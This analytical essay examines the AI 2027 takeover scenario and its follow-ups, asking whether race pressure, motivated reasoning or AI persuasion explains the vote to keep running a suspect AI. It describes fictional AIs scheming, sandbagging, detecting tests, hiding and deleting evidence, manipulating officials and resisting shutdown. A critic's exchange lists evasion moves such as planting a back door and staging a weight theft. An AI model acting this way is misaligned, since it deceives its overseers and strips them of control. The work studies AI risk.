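# Race Pressure or AI Persuasion: Why Humans Give In to Misaligned AI in Takeover Stories of 2024 to 2026

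## The stories and the decision they turn on

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of AI's near future, written as a story. Its plot depends on a decision in October 2027. Safety researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, suspect that their newest AI system, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company's oversight committee to stop all internal use of it. The committee hears from them and from colleagues who think the evidence is too weak, then votes to keep using Agent-4. Less than three years later, AIs descended from Agent-4 kill almost all of humanity.

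The people in charge may keep the AI running because it talks them into trusting it, or because they have reasons of their own, such as fear of losing to China. The difference matters for any policy lessons drawn from the story, because protecting officials from a highly persuasive AI and easing the pressure of a race require different measures.

### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. He wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI safety advocacy organisation, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecasts chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their material to make it more engaging. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according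 to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The group started from the present day and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the "race" ending first, in which the committee keeps using Agent-4, and it reflects what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending from the same branching point because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They endorse neither branch as a plan, but they think slowing down is the better choice.

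The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives its goal as predictive accuracy and credits about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing simulations of how advanced AI might arrive) and comments from more than a hundred people. The project's *About Us* page instead mentions "more than a dozen" exercises behind the scenario and over 30 run in all. The year in the title was the writers' single most likely date for AI that matches humans across the board, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Events have so far moved more slowly than the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026.

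### The plot and its cast

OpenBrain leads the American field and uses each AI system to speed up the research that produces the next one. China, whose companies combine their work under the fictional company DeepCent, has far fewer chips. In early 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the files that make up the trained model. Agent-3 automates programming. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. It also begins to scheme against the company, and Agent-3, which monitors it, detects signs of this. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, with ten votes split between company leaders and government representatives, to decide what to do. In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs its successor,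 Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and then the government. Agent-5 makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the AI they create together releases biological weapons in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, outside experts help catch it lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company then builds more transparent systems and eventually a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) that obeys the committee.

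Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. *AI 2027* attributes this to training. OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks and only a little for honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. These conditions favor a system that likes succeeding at tasks and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. Agent-3 is also misaligned, in that it tries to look good to its overseers more than to be good, but unlike Agent-4, it has no plan against them.

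A *warning sign* is evidence available to decision-makers that an AI may be misaligned, whether or not it is conclusive. The OpenBrain team has two main ones. First, when Agent-3 adds random "noise" to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a system worse if it is doing its best, so the improvement raises the suspicion that Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly. Second, probes, which are tools for detecting telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover where the work gives no reason for them. But probes also raise false alarms, and nobody at OpenBrain can rule out that these are false.

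The evidence against the AI looks stronger in the AI Futures Project's short plot summary than in the full text. In the summary, researchers discover before the decision that the AI has been lying to them about its interpretability research (work on reading a model's inner workings). In the full text, they establish this only in the slowdown ending, after the committee has voted to investigate, and the discovery finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. The full text is the version to go by, and in it the committee has suspicion but no proof when it votes, which makes its choice easier to understand than the summary suggests.

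*Capitulation* is a decision to keep using an AI, or to give it more power, despite warning signs. The word covers the vote on Agent-4 and the later decisions to give authority to Agent-5. People can capitulate in this sense after honestly weighing bad options, so the word does not imply that they were cowards or fools.

*Race pressure* is the belief that pausing would hand a decisive lead to a rival country or company. It can move people whether or not the rival is really that close. *Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence more leniently because one wants a particular conclusion to be true. The two are easy to confuse. An official who accepts that Agent-4 may well be dangerous, and keeps it anyway because DeepCent is two months behind, is acting under race pressure. If the same official decides that Agent-4 is probably safe because the alternative is unbearable, that is motivated reasoning,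 which race pressure could have caused, but so could money, career or pride.

*Superpersuasion* is an ability to change people's beliefs or actions well beyond that of the best human persuaders. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats it as extreme charisma rather than hypnosis. He ranks the most popular student at school below a very good salesman, and the salesman below Steve Jobs, then supposes that an AI could be at least one step above Jobs. He argues that charisma seems to follow a bell curve, and that how charming the most charming person alive is depends on how many people there are. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if that person were also at the limit of what is possible. This argument makes superpersuasion conceivable, but it doesn't establish how much the extra charisma would help when the listener has strong reasons to resist. Alexander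 reports that the team debated whether to include the ability and ended up only "weakly predicting" it.

### Two readings and a third possibility

Much in the story supports reading it as one about persuasion. Agent-5 is much better at office politics than any group of humans, becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and makes even people who distrust it less wary. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which discusses a critique by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the AIs as having "successfully convinced corporate and political leadership to trust them". On this reading, an AI so much better than humans at winning trust would have won theirs whatever they believed at the start, and the decisive safeguard would have been to keep it away from the people who could switch it off.

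The other reading attributes the decision mainly to the humans' own motives. The committee members believe that America could lose the lead if it pauses, and the AI Futures Project adds in its summary that the officials who decide "stand to lose a lot of power" if research slows. It also lists as a lesson that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. The project says that the AI's persuasive skill makes the rollout go smoothly in the race ending, but that the rollout itself is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". Later in the same discussion, Kokotajlo imagines leaders who trust Agent-5 and are thinking about competitors, terrorists and China.

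So both sides can quote the authors, sometimes from lines close together, because persuasion and race pressure work together in the plot. When the AI wants wider deployment, it cites the race with China, and the argument succeeds because the race is real and its listeners already fear losing it. A persuader who tells people what they were inclined to believe may need very little skill. Defenders of the persuasion reading therefore have to show not only that the AI persuades somebody, but that its listeners would have chosen differently if it had been no better at persuading than an able human.

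Neither reading applies if nobody ever has a decision to make. In a footnote to the passage where Agent-4's scheming is discovered, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that the scheming would have gone unnoticed. They note that Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant skills, that an AI might need very little sabotage to pass its goals on to its successor, and that they do not know how hard a real company would look. In that version there is no memo, leak or vote, and people do not give in to the AI but simply keep using it because they know of no reason to stop.

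Here the AI uses *evidence control*, which means shaping what its overseers see by hiding, selecting or fabricating evidence. This differs from persuasion, although both lead to misplaced trust. Someone misled by a persuasive AI could in principle find the truth by going back to the data, but evidence control makes the data themselves misleading, so a calm, disinterested committee would do no better than an eager one. Agent-5 uses both methods in the race ending, which is one reason readers disagree about what it does to its overseers.

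### What a story can be evidence of

Scenario writers decide how everyone in their story behaves. If the committee gives way to fear of China, that is because five people thought it would, or thought it made a good scene. Their text can therefore tell us something about what they believe causes what, and here it is a fairly good guide, because they set out to be accurate and chose each step for its plausibility. Lifland, quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described the work as writing down "what we thought would happen" and then making it enjoyable to read. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's successor scenario of July 2026, looks back at companies racing to build AIs smarter than humans and says the group had predicted that this would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It is a weaker guide to what they expect people to do, since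 Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a recommendation and not a prediction.

When *AI 2027* gives a reason, such as DeepCent being two months behind, that is good evidence of what its authors think would sway a committee. An omission is poor evidence that they think something unimportant, since Kokotajlo has said that they were under pressure to keep the story simple and short, and that he expects real events to be messier. The slowdown ending deserves less weight than the race ending, because the authors chose its steps with a hopeful result in mind.

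None of this shows how a real committee would vote. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms admires the scenario and finds only the race ending, of its two, realistic. But he warns that choosing the most plausible next step each time invites the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Any particular war, scandal or terrorist attack is unlikely, so it never gets picked, and the story is unrealistically smooth because some such shock will almost certainly come. Even if each of a plot's ten steps is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole plot comes true only about 11 percent of the time. *AI 2027* itself calls much of the work guesswork, and compares predicting the moves of a superhuman AI to predicting those of a far stronger chess player.

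Their record on 2025 doesn't help much here either, because those predictions were about the state of AI that year and the committee does not meet until October 2027. Evidence about how people behave when an AI looks untrustworthy has to come from exercises, experiments and the conduct of actual companies and governments.

### Removing one cause

We can still test the stories' logic by removing one cause from the plot, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking whether the same people would make the same decision. We can remove race pressure by putting DeepCent two years behind instead of two months, and superpersuasion by making the AI argue no better than a capable human adviser. Motivated reasoning is harder to remove cleanly, but we can imagine giving the same file to people with nothing to gain from either answer.

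If removing a cause changes the decision, the cause was necessary. If the decision stays the same, either the cause had no effect or the decision was *overdetermined*, meaning that it had several causes, each enough to produce it alone. For example, if two fires would each have burned down a house, putting out one doesn't save the house, but both fires were still dangerous. To tell these cases apart, we also need to keep one cause, remove the others, and check whether it would have been enough. Alexander uses the same idea when he writes that the scenario is "overdetermined enough" for little to change if superpersuasion turns out to be impossible. He is describing the whole scenario, though, and the answer may differ for individual decisions. The committee votes on Agent-4 before Agent-5 exists, while Agent-5 itself argues for the later grants of power to it, so the vote and the grants need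 separate tests.

A cause can also affect when people make a decision without changing what they decide. Alexander thinks persuasive skill would speed things up, because an AI can use it to build support for its plans before it has factories or robots. Without it, the same officials might say yes six months later, a long delay in a story that takes about four months to go from first suspicion to lost control.

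## The race with China and the vote on Agent-4

Fear of losing to China drives American decisions in *AI 2027* for months before anyone suspects Agent-4. By the time the Oversight Committee meets in October 2027, the government has committed to staying ahead, and Chinese overtures on arms control have failed. Any influence an AI has on the vote adds to that pressure.

### From the theft to the memo

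In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. One copy of Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands at once. AI moves from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities. When someone suggests nationalising the company, the President sides with advisers from the tech industry, who warn that this could destroy what makes it valuable, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract.

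China steals the model before these can help. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, the thieves use an insider's login to copy about 4 percent of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. DeepCent now has a recent American model to build on, and the Americans have seen how far China will go to catch up. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

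Under the tighter security, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance from May onward. The company also sidelines or fires some employees who might become whistleblowers, including people sympathetic to AI safety. The safety team still gets its hearing in October, but by then it probably has fewer allies at the company.

By August, AIs do most of the AI research, and the mood among the few officials who know this is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. They ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwar. The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he worries that the AIs may be doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. The White House knows that the public dislikes AI, but its officials believe they must keep developing more capable systems or "they will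 catastrophically lose to China".

This is a plain case of race pressure, which Kokotajlo and colleagues trace to the speed of research and its military uses. AI advice plays only a small part at this stage. Agent-3 has begun to help OpenBrain with strategy, including its relations with the government. When employees ask about the race, it mentions some serious theoretical concerns and adds that current methods seem to be working. But Agent-3 tends to tell people what they already think, so an official or executive who consulted it would mostly have heard their own opinion repeated.

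The government's contingency plans deal mostly with the risk of losing its lead to China. If that lead is in danger, it can use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry, to take computing power from the trailing American companies and give it to OpenBrain. As a last resort, the Pentagon prepares strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, which most officials consider unlikely. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty. They can model it on nuclear treaties, and large data centres are hard to hide. Officials still prefer to extend the American lead unilaterally.

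China wants a treaty more than the United States does, because it is losing the race. It has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, against 70 percent for all American companies, and DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and moving at half its pace. China's overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere". They fail a month before Agent-4 arrives and three months before Agent-5, so neither AI can have persuaded anyone to reject them.

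### What the committee hears

In September the safety team asks OpenBrain to put Agent-4 on hold, return to Agent-3, and use Agent-3 to design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate because the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and, if only America pauses, China could take the lead and with it control of the future.

OpenBrain leads DeepCent by two months and is now making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. At that rate, an eight-week pause would lose it about as much progress as human researchers alone would make in eight years. But DeepCent is slower. At the August rates, it would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two, though its research is also speeding up. A few weeks of tests would have narrowed the lead without ending it. Searching for a new and safer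 design would have been riskier.

The memo leaks in October, which puts pressure on the government from the other side. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The tech industry and the intelligence agencies answer that America is in an arms race and has to be first.

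In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of the committee's briefing, the worried researchers say that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it brings a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents, who include researchers and executives, reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is still two months behind. They say slowing down would give up the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they regard both as extreme and unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which the company gives Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring and carries on at almost full speed.

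The opponents' case depends on both the weakness of the evidence and the threat from China. If weak evidence were the only problem, the sensible response would be to gather more, but the Chinese threat makes delay risky. That threat is a reason to keep Agent-4 only if Agent-4 is probably on America's side, since relying on an AI that is working against it would not help America win the race. The committee therefore has to judge both how likely the safety team is to be right and how much a delay would hurt America's position in the race.

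On the second point, the opponents make the choice look harder than it is. They name two ways to protect the lead, strikes and a treaty, but leave out the August plan to concentrate computing power at OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. They also call a treaty unlikely, but it is unlikely mainly because the Americans do not want one. China has already asked for talks and has just joined the calls for a pause.

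These gaps may come from the order in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the two endings. They wrote the race ending first, where they had no use for the August plan, and needed a way to save the American lead only when they wrote the other one. This explains the gaps at least as well as supposing that the opponents are arguing in bad faith, or that the writers wanted to show a committee hearing a slanted case.

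### Two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The story is the same in both until the vote. Two of the ten members therefore decide the outcome, since a single switched vote would have produced a tie.

AI 2027 gives no separate reason for the vote to continue, so the arguments in the briefing have to explain it. It attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public is just as angry in the race ending, where the members have read the same memo, and DeepCent is just as close behind in the slowdown ending, so each vote goes against strong pressure. The scenario evidently treats fear of China and fear of Agent-4 as nearly balanced among the members, so that either could prevail without lobbying by Agent-4.

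The 6–4 margin may partly reflect the story's structure, since a story that splits in two needs a decision that could believably go either way. A 9–1 vote would have made one of the endings implausible. The two endings reverse the vote, but only the race ending fits Kokotajlo's description of the scenario to Lawfare as the team's "best guess at each moment". The vote to continue is therefore the better guide to what the team expects of a real committee, which is that fear of China and doubts about the evidence would win narrowly while the AI stays silent.

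The two majorities also want more similar things than the names of the endings suggest. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running, against the safety team's request. It locks the copies' shared memory, so they must write to each other in English, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about the same research, and the company shuts Agent-4 down only after the copies contradict one another. The majority in the race ending also gets some safety measures, but these are quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. So the two swing members decide whether OpenBrain investigates the warning signs or patches them over, and they could favor an investigation while still being afraid of China.

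OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1, a more transparent model that speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December the American lead is gone, as opponents of the slowdown had warned. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act as planned, which leaves OpenBrain with five times DeepCent's computing power, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by about a quarter. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a model that speeds up research 200-fold against DeepCent's 150-fold. Race pressure in *AI 2027* thus rests on a real danger, but the people who feel it are wrong, at least in the slowdown ending, to treat a lost lead as permanent.

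In the slowdown ending, Chinese leaders face a similar decision but choose not to slow down. They learn what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that DeepCent's own model has the same fault. Slowing down would put them further behind, so they look for a fix that would barely delay them. Hundreds of experts on both sides of the Pacific say they have one. DeepCent, which has even less expertise in alignment than OpenBrain had in August, picks one that seems good to everyone present. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "wishful thinking" and mention no persuasion by the model itself. This is the clearest case in either ending of people giving in to race pressure.

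### Why Agent-4 does not lobby

Agent-4 has a lot to lose in October, and it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. In an online discussion of the scenario, a critic asked why it lets the company lock its shared memory without resisting. The critic pointed out that Agent-4 knows the methods that could expose it and could read the safety team's messages on the network it guards.

One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication but decided not to change the story. He offered several explanations. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to be sure of getting its way. If it could get its way through politics, he said, "that's what we depict in the Race ending anyway", and the objection would then count against the slowdown ending. Agent-4 also might not have seen the committee decide on the lock, and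 hacking or escaping while people were collecting evidence would have been very risky.

The critic was not satisfied and listed moves that seemed fairly safe for Agent-4. It could have hidden a back door in the company's network, or let a competitor steal its weights in a way that looked like an ordinary security failure. It could also have influenced the humans politically, by leaking the misdeeds of committee members and of employees who favored safety, or by giving better advice to the faction that wanted to go faster. The critic also doubted that anyone could prepare the memory lock without the AI in charge of security finding out. The author accepted that such strategies were plausible, though he thought the back door and the theft were riskier than the political strategy. He said none of them had come up in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He called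 the objection the best the team had received so far.

The remark about the race ending is the part of this exchange that best supports the persuasion reading. If Agent-4 was quietly helping the faction that wanted to continue, it might have swung the two deciding votes, but the published story doesn't show it doing so. The AI politics in the race ending starts with Agent-5 in November, after the vote. The author may have meant that later activity, or he may have been allowing for influence behind the scenes in October. Either way, lobbying would only have made the race ending more likely, since he and his colleagues had already reached six votes for continuing without it and thought that outcome plausible on other grounds.

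The wargames are weaker evidence than they look. The people who played Agent-4 either did not think of lobbying the committee or chose not to, but they were no better at politics than the other players, so their choices can't show what a much better politician would have tried.

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, Agent-4 fights back. It uses one of the critic's moves and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It also deletes incriminating records from its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, a rival American company's AI that the government has assigned to test it. Agent-4 is mostly controlling the evidence, and it does this well enough that human scientists find the test results ambiguous. The American leaders know that shutting Agent-4 down could lose them the race with China, but they also reason that if they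 race ahead with a misaligned AI, the AI will win, not the United States. The President orders the shutdown because the White House will not keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

So an Agent-4 that resists does not automatically survive, even in a story by the same group where persuasion plays a larger role. But the follow-up is not directly comparable to the October vote. Early in the follow-up, China is more than six months behind instead of two, and the United States has another strong AI to fall back on, so it seems to lose less by giving up Agent-4. The AI Futures Project also assumed from the start that the government would respond somewhat more competently.

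### The refused treaty

In the race ending, China makes a much better offer in November 2027, when DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced AI could help America overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own case that the AIs may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public favors negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The President nods, and the race continues.

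Race pressure does not explain this refusal very well. The October proposal was for America to stop alone, but in November both countries would stop, which would have preserved America's three-month lead if China kept its word. OpenBrain's leaders want to win, which would benefit their company, and they do not say that China would cheat. In October the argument against slowing down was that China was so close, but in November the argument against stopping is that China is falling behind.

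The decisions on China follow a pattern across both endings:

| Date | DeepCent's position | What American leaders do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Two months behind | Turn down Chinese overtures |
| October 2027 | Two months behind | Vote 6–4, to continue or to slow down |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | Refuse the pause treaty |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | Reach no deal |
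| February 2028, slowdown ending | Behind again | Choose to race for victory |

Apart from the slowdown vote, American leaders keep racing whether China is behind, level or falling back. In the slowdown ending, with Agent-4 shut down, the two countries fail to reach a deal in December because neither wants to appear to give in and neither trusts the technical means of detecting cheating. In February the President asks for advice from Safer-3, an AI that his experts have good reason to trust. It sets out three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race hard at the risk of war, or make a deal that would also leave more time for caution. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he picks the second, which Kokotajlo and colleagues label "We win, they lose". American leaders therefore pass up a deal in August, December and February with no misaligned AI urging them to. These scenes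 are the best evidence that Kokotajlo and colleagues saw the November refusal as normal behavior for the people involved.

Yet AI 2027 calls its November chapter "Superhuman Politicking", and a reader who remembers the title may well remember the refused treaty as Agent-5's work. The order of events partly supports that. Earlier in the chapter, the Oversight Committee is overjoyed by Agent-5's plans, which include a decisive victory over China. OpenBrain's leaders then go to the President, and some of their confidence that they are winning must come from Agent-5.

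Still, the title fits the earlier part of the chapter better, where Agent-5 wins more freedom to act inside the company. The scenario is explicit when an AI does the convincing, as in 2028, when Agent-5 "convinces the US military" that China is building terrifying new weapons. In the treaty scene, the people who speak and the one who nods are all human. Cabinet members and military leaders can't talk to Agent-5 directly until December, so in November its influence on the President would have had to pass through other people. Agent-5 may have made OpenBrain's leaders more confident, but they had wanted to stay ahead of China long before Agent-5 existed.

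A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, another takeover scenario, called the refused treaty a "relatively mild example" of what an AI with wildly superhuman political skill might achieve, and put the chance of refusal at more than 10 percent even without any manipulation. The same reader had doubted that subtle manipulation by a merely superhuman AI could shift the odds of a chief executive taking over the world by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would still matter a great deal for the treaty, raising a 10 percent chance of refusal to about 53 percent. But if the chance was already 80 percent, even perfect manipulation could add only 20 points. The repeated failures to reach a deal suggest that the intended starting figure is well above 10 percent.

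Their later proposals point the same way. According to Axios, the team now recommends an agreement among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries advancing slowly instead of "racing each other in secrecy". In *AI 2040*, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make the kind of verified deal that Americans refuse in *AI 2027*, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. People who blamed the disaster mainly on a persuasive AI might have started with rules about who may talk to it. But a slowdown would also delay such an AI, so someone who feared persuasion most could support the same treaty.

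## Commercial incentives and motivated reasoning

By the time the Oversight Committee meets in October 2027, OpenBrain has been playing down warnings about its AIs for six months. The company started doing this before Agent-4 existed, and its staff did not need an AI to persuade them.

### How warnings lose force

In April, the safety team tries to make sure that Agent-3 has the goals the company intends, but the researchers can neither set those goals directly nor check them. As training goes on, Agent-3 appears to fabricate data and cover up failures less often, so it has become either more honest or better at lying. It may have absorbed the company's rules, as hoped, but its behavior is also consistent with an AI that will act differently once its circumstances change, or one that is plotting and biding its time. Most people with access to the project assume the best because nobody has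 specific evidence of anything worse.

OpenBrain's general attitude, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, is that its methods seem to work well enough and "the burden of proof is therefore on any naysayers". Nearly all the evidence in April fits both a safe AI and a dangerous one, so OpenBrain continues, where a company that demanded proof of safety would have had to stop. When OpenBrain's staff notice bad behavior, they patch it without knowing whether they have fixed the cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues later list decision-makers' "insufficient willingness" to give up performance for safety among the reasons the company's alignment work fails.

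In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some of the people most likely to press such doubts. Losing staff does the company little harm because AIs now do so much of the work.

The next warning comes in July. OpenBrain's American competitors have released AIs that come close to the automated programmer it had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model one week before the release, and their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. One evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on its resistance to misuse while it runs on the company's own servers, even though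 China stole Agent-2's weights from those servers five months earlier.

This danger comes from people misusing an AI, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenBrain would keep a misaligned one. But it shows how much risk the company will accept to stay ahead of its competitors. In August, OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are fully obedient, although its own checks on Agent-3 were inconclusive.

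### How good the evidence is

Besides the noise experiment and the probe readings, the case against Agent-4 in September rests on "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. These experiments give fairly clear evidence that if Agent-4 were scheming, OpenBrain's training would not fix it and its tests would not reveal it, but they do not show that Agent-4 is scheming.

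Each warning sign has an innocent explanation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is "no smoking gun". Prompts and small changes often affect AI systems in ways nobody understands. Agent-4 has to think about deception as part of its alignment research, though the probes also detect thoughts about deception during other work. The less worried researchers point out that both the probes and the adversarial tests produce false positives.

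But explaining the signs away one at a time understates their combined weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee member initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Agent-4 is scheming, and that each of the two signs is three times as likely from a scheming AI as from an honest one. One sign raises the chance to 25 percent. Both raise it to 50 percent if they are independent, and to something less if they share an innocent cause. The result is alarming in either case, though it doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming.

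The less worried researchers also argue that Agent-4 could do little harm even if it were misaligned, because Agent-3 monitors it in secure data centres. This argument is much weaker, because Agent-4 is far more capable than its monitor and runs the company's cybersecurity.

Agent-4 causes some of the ambiguity itself. OpenBrain's tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it can tell when it is being tested and behaves well. It also does badly on purpose at some unrelated tasks, guessing that researchers will use them as a comparison in experiments like the one with noise, but it picks the wrong tasks. Controlling the evidence in these ways helps keep the case against Agent-4 weak, but the humans still choose how to respond to a weak case.

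The evidence was arguably inconclusive, but the slowdown ending shows that OpenBrain could have got better evidence. The companies already had AI lie detectors but had ignored them because of their many false alarms. Once OpenBrain's researchers collect Agent-4's actual lies, they can train a better detector. They also bring in outsiders, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say reduces groupthink in a team of about ten.

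In the race ending, the chief executive's compromise prevails instead. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the chief executive "feigns neutrality", which is a tactic rather than motivated reasoning, because someone pretending to be undecided knows which side they are on. The compromise lets a worried committee member vote to continue and still feel that they have done something about safety. The company changes its written rules for the model, retrains it a little and makes some other quick fixes, after which the warning signs disappear.

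OpenBrain's leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that the fixes have dealt with the risk. Yet their own model organisms had shown that a scheming AI could go through such training unchanged and still appear safe afterwards. If a scheming Agent-4 would pass as readily as an honest one, passing is no evidence that it is honest, and a member who was at 50 percent before the fixes should still be there. The leaders accept the result as proof of safety, even though it is weaker evidence than the warning signs they had dismissed as too weak to prove danger.

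This double standard separates a biased reading from a cautious one, and the text supports the charge of bias mainly for events after the vote. The slowdown ending adds to that support. The leaders finally shut Agent-4 down when isolated copies of it contradict one another about their research, evidence that, according to a footnote, "would be far more than enough" for most people. In the race ending, weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's lies, and it responds with needlessly confusing explanations. The safety team's urgent memos about this join a "giant pile" that the company is already ignoring.

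Readers should allow for hindsight when judging the leaders, though, because only readers learn in September that Agent-4 is guilty. Before the vote, the leaders had fair doubts about the evidence, even if they applied an unfair rule to it.

### Believing what one wants to believe

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed decades of experiments on how wishes affect judgment. She distinguished wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People with a preferred conclusion still try to be rational, but they search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer. This gives them what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

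In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had a reason to reject the claim, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious. In a later study with B. R. Sherman, readers with a reason to reject a piece of research rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones.

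Kunda argues that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". This limit fits the two endings well, since OpenBrain's leaders want the same thing in both. They can find a respectable reason to doubt the evidence while it consists of probes that might be wrong, but not once the copies of Agent-4 have told contradictory lies.

Kunda also takes seriously the rival explanation that people may reject unwelcome evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe, not because they wish it were false. OpenBrain's leaders have had months of AIs that seemed to behave, so they might sincerely expect another false alarm. Kunda's caffeine study tried to rule out this explanation by including men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as women but had nothing to fear from the article. The slowdown ending has no equally good comparison group. The heads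 of the other American AI companies are "much less sanguine" about OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. But their experience has been different, so their beliefs may be too, and because they want to keep their own power, they have a motive to think badly of a competitor. Their disagreement therefore can't show that OpenBrain's leaders are biased.

The review describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. OpenBrain's leaders argued over the safety team's memo in September, and the White House set up the Oversight Committee in October. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, the committee's company members became accountable too late for it to help much, but its government members may not have seen the evidence before then.

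### The comparison with Challenger

Those experiments mostly concern single judgments by individuals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation gets used to warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had objected to the launch the night before because they worried how cold weather would affect the seals. A presidential commission blamed managers who were under pressure to keep to the schedule.

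In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she first believed this account but later gave it up. In more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. The engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves judged the damaged seals an acceptable risk in earlier analyses. She concluded that the disaster came from a mistake, not misconduct.

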